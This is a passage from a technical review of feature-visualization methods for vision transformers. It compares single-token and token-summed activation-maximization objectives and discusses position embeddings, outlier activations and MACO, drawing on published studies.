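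The feed-forward layer uses the same weights for every token, much as a convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position. The $i$-th of the 3,072 numbers, taken over all tokens, therefore corresponds to a channel, and its value at one token corresponds to a neuron. With $A[p,i]$ for that value, the objectives are:

| Objective | Counterpart in a vision transformer | Activations covered, of 196 × 3,072 |
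|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $A[p,i]$, with $p$ and $i$ fixed | 1 |
| Channel | $\sum_p A[p,i]$, with $i$ fixed | 196 |
| Layer | $\sum_{p,i} A[p,i]^2$ | 602,112 |

A convolutional layer has one obvious output, but activations can be read from several places in a transformer block. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that these places capture different kinds of information. A caption that names only a block and an index therefore leaves the target unclear.

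### A single token can depend on the whole image

A convolutional neuron's receptive field limits where its pattern can appear. In a vision transformer, one attention step can bring a token information from any patch, so the learned weights determine whether the pattern stays in one place.

Suppose an image has four patches, each described by one number $x_p$, and attention gives them equal weight. The first token becomes

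$$x_1 + \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4).$$

Its gradient is 1.25 for its own patch and 0.25 for each of the others. If the norm of the image is fixed, the best image has five times as much contrast in the first patch as in each of the others. If the program only limits the range of each pixel, all four patches reach full contrast and the picture is no longer local. The sum over all four tokens has a gradient of 2 for every patch, so it favours no position.

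The web page *Transformer and Mixer Features* shows both kinds of picture for ViT-B/32, which has patches 32 pixels wide. The pictures start from noise and are optimized to maximize outputs of the feed-forward layers, either at one token or at all of them. The one-token pictures generally concentrate on the region of the token's own patch. The page also shows pictures for MLP-Mixer, a similar network that mixes patches without attention. There, a one-token picture typically covers the whole image or a region unrelated to the patch, and by the fourth block some pictures don't show which patch the neuron belongs to. Maximizing neurons at all positions produces pictures that differ less between the two networks.

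MLP-Mixer also adds each block's result to its input, so the $t_p$ term in the formula can't by itself explain why the transformer's pictures are more local. The transformer's learned attention weights probably matter too. The page has examples rather than measurements, but they suggest that a one-token picture can be local even though the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

### Position embeddings

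Without position embeddings, a vision transformer would treat its patches as an unordered set. Shuffling them would shuffle the outputs in the same way and leave the sum over tokens unchanged. The token-summed objective would therefore not favour images whose neighbouring patches fit together. A wheel spread over four patches would score the same if those patches were scattered across the image.

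Position embeddings let the network use the arrangement of the patches, but they also allow a channel to respond differently to the same patch in different places. Suppose a channel computes $\max(0,\, x_p + e_p)$, where $x_p$ depends on the patch and $e_p$ on the position embedding. If $e_p$ is 0 in the upper half of the image and −3 in the lower half, a patch with $x_p = 2$ activates the channel only in the upper half. A position embedding can act directly on any token, whereas the effect of padding starts at the border.

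It is unclear how strong this effect is for individual channels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, position information shrinks to roughly two dimensions out of 768 in later layers. Many later channels might therefore depend little on position, though a channel that lines up with those two dimensions could still depend on it heavily.

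### Summing one feature over all patches

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied the token-summed objective in the table to the output of the GELU. They started from random noise and took 400 steps of Adam, with a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to 0. At each step they made eight copies of the image, altered by shifts of up to 32 pixels, random colour changes, and noise that faded out over the run. They also lightly penalised differences between neighbouring pixels.

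These settings suit a sum over tokens much better than a single token. In ViT-B/16, a shift of 32 pixels is two patches, so a one-token objective with the same jitter would average over a window of about 5 × 5 tokens.

The pictures followed the same general progression as in convolutional networks, from edges and textures in early layers to parts and then whole objects. The picture for one layer 5 feature looked like gravel. The photograph that activated this feature most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the feature was active on the stones but not on the lizard. A feature in layer 6 responded to grass together with snow. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 models, including several variants of the basic design.

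The method failed on queries, keys and values, where high-frequency patterns dominated and early layers looked no different from deep ones. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs too many concepts into 768 numbers, while the 3,072 numbers inside the feed-forward layer leave room to separate them. The method may also have failed on queries and keys because attention uses only their dot products, which stay the same if both are rotated in the same way. A single entry of a query therefore has no special role in the calculation, whereas GELU acts on each entry in the feed-forward layer separately.

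An example from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, shows a limit of summed objectives. The optimized picture for one feature showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the feature most suggested that it responds to many copies of any object. Summing over tokens can produce repeats for many features, so we can't tell from the picture alone whether this feature responds to repetition or to people.

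### Spatial information near the output

The gravel example suggests that tokens mostly keep information about their own patches. To test this more systematically, Ghiasi and colleagues took the photographs that activated each feature most and blacked out every patch where the feature was inactive. They then blacked out a growing share of the active patches and measured how much activity remained. In every layer except the last, the activity fell roughly linearly, as we would expect if each remaining patch keeps its activation when others disappear.

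The pattern did not hold in the last layer, where a feature that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image. Ghiasi and colleagues also applied the final classifier, which normally takes the class token as input, to individual patch tokens without retraining it.

| Test on ViT-B/16 | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Normal network | 84.20% |
| Classifier applied to one patch token, average over patches | 75.75% |
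| Classifier applied to one patch token, best patch | 80.16% |
| Class token kept apart from the patches until the last block | 78.61% |

Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last layer acts like learned global average pooling, giving all tokens roughly the same information. If so, the one-token and token-summed objectives should produce similar pictures in that layer, and the choice between them should matter more in earlier layers. Ghiasi and colleagues did not make one-token pictures, so this remains a prediction.

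Some networks also average the tokens explicitly. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026), the classifier receives the class token and the mean of the patch tokens. In the final layer of such a network, the token-summed objective raises a quantity the classifier uses directly, as the channel objective does before global average pooling.

### Features that respond away from the object

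DINOv2 also has features that are active everywhere except on a particular object, which reverses the usual link between a token and its patch. Fel, Wang and colleagues found these features by training a sparse autoencoder on the network's tokens, and called them "Elsewhere" concepts. The network's features for classification include many of them.

For such a feature, the pictures expected from the two objectives can be swapped. Suppose its activation is 1 at every token outside the object when the object is in the image, and 0 otherwise. One object that covers four patches gives a sum of 192 over the 196 tokens. Ten such objects give only 156, and an image without the object gives 0. The token-summed objective therefore favours a single small object. One object or several can satisfy the one-token objective, as long as none covers the chosen patch. A researcher who looked only at that patch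 would miss what activates the feature. Fel and colleagues did not generate pictures by maximizing these features, so the example does not show what a program would find.

### Later pictures from summed objectives

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi apply one method to three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. For the transformer, they choose one of the 768 numbers in a block's hidden state and aggregate it over all tokens, without stating whether they use a sum or a mean. They adjust the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, and take 1,000 steps. The first two layers produced dots, lines and stripes that resemble fabric, layers 3 and 4 more structured patterns, and layer 5 complex patterns across the whole image.

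They show hidden-layer pictures only for layers 1 to 5. This fits the results of Ghiasi and colleagues, who maximized 768-number inputs to the attention layers. Their pictures for early layers were roughly meaningful, but those for deeper layers were hard to interpret. They also warn that pictures for the same index can look similar in successive layers, because each block adds its result to the numbers it receives.

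Zhu and Cangelosi describe the transformer's class pictures as more diffuse than those of the convolutional networks and attribute this to attention. Their comparison can't establish the cause, since the networks also differ in size and training. The small changes they made to photographs to fool ViT-B/16 formed a grid, possibly because of its patches. A grid with 16-pixel spacing in a picture from this network would therefore deserve the same suspicion as a grid matching a convolutional layer's stride.

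The recipe from *Feature Visualization* works poorly on vision transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that its pictures for a vision transformer's classes contained far more high-frequency content than photographs do, which they had not seen with VGG. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in photographs and adjusts only the phases. They used it to visualize channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT, another vision transformer.

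MACO also randomly crops the image at every step, to about a quarter of its size on average. A pattern has to appear in most crops to keep the score high, which may encourage repeats under any objective. For a one-token objective, the cropping would also change which part of the image lies under the chosen token from step to step.

Repeats appear even when the objective doesn't sum over tokens. Görgün and colleagues maximized class scores for ViT-L/32, a larger network, and got highly repetitive pictures with both MACO and the older recipe. The network assigned the intended class to only 25 percent of the MACO pictures and 17 percent of the others, compared with 90 percent for their own activation-matching method. Attention could contribute to the repeats. Every extra copy of a pattern raises the average a token receives if the token spreads its attention evenly, but further copies add almost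 nothing if it puts nearly all its weight on one copy.

In a study with 174 participants, MACO pictures helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more, while pictures made with the older method didn't help significantly more than seeing no pictures. The vision transformer was harder to interpret than VGG16 and ResNet-50. Zimmermann and colleagues left synthetic images of vision transformers out of their own study because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them. They also considered one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure hard to justify.

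### Squared activations and outlier tokens

Extremely high activations are a problem for the layer objective. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports them in a few patch tokens of large CLIP and DINOv2 transformers, at positions that vary from image to image. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), earlier work found that tokens with unusually large norms appear in areas with little information.

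Squaring makes such outliers dominate. Suppose a block outputs 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, and every activation is 1 except for a single 400. That activation contributes 160,000 to the sum of squares, more than the other 150,527 activations combined. Its weight in the gradient is also 400 times that of any other activation. Maximizing the layer could therefore mainly strengthen whatever feeds the outlier, which may have little to do with what the photograph shows.

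In a version of DINOv2 with registers, the massive activations occur in one register, so including or excluding the registers could completely change a layer picture. *Transformer and Mixer Features* shows a DeepDream picture made from a photograph with ViT-B/32, but it doesn't specify which part of the network was maximized, so we can't tell from the picture whether outliers matter in practice.

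### What remains untested

None of these studies compares the one-token and token-summed objectives under the same settings. The human experiments do not help either, because the one that used synthetic images of a vision transformer tested only class outputs. Evidence from real images gives some indirect support for looking at single tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features are much easier to interpret when people see the patch that activates a feature most, not just the whole photograph.

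The effect of position embeddings would be simple to measure in a standard vision transformer. A researcher could optimize an image to maximize one feature at one token, shift the image by a whole number of patches, wrapping it around at the edges, and compare the feature's original activation with its activation at the token where the pattern lands. The shift only rearranges the patches, and the network has no padding between them, so the two activations would be equal without position embeddings. Any difference beyond rounding error must therefore come from the embeddings.
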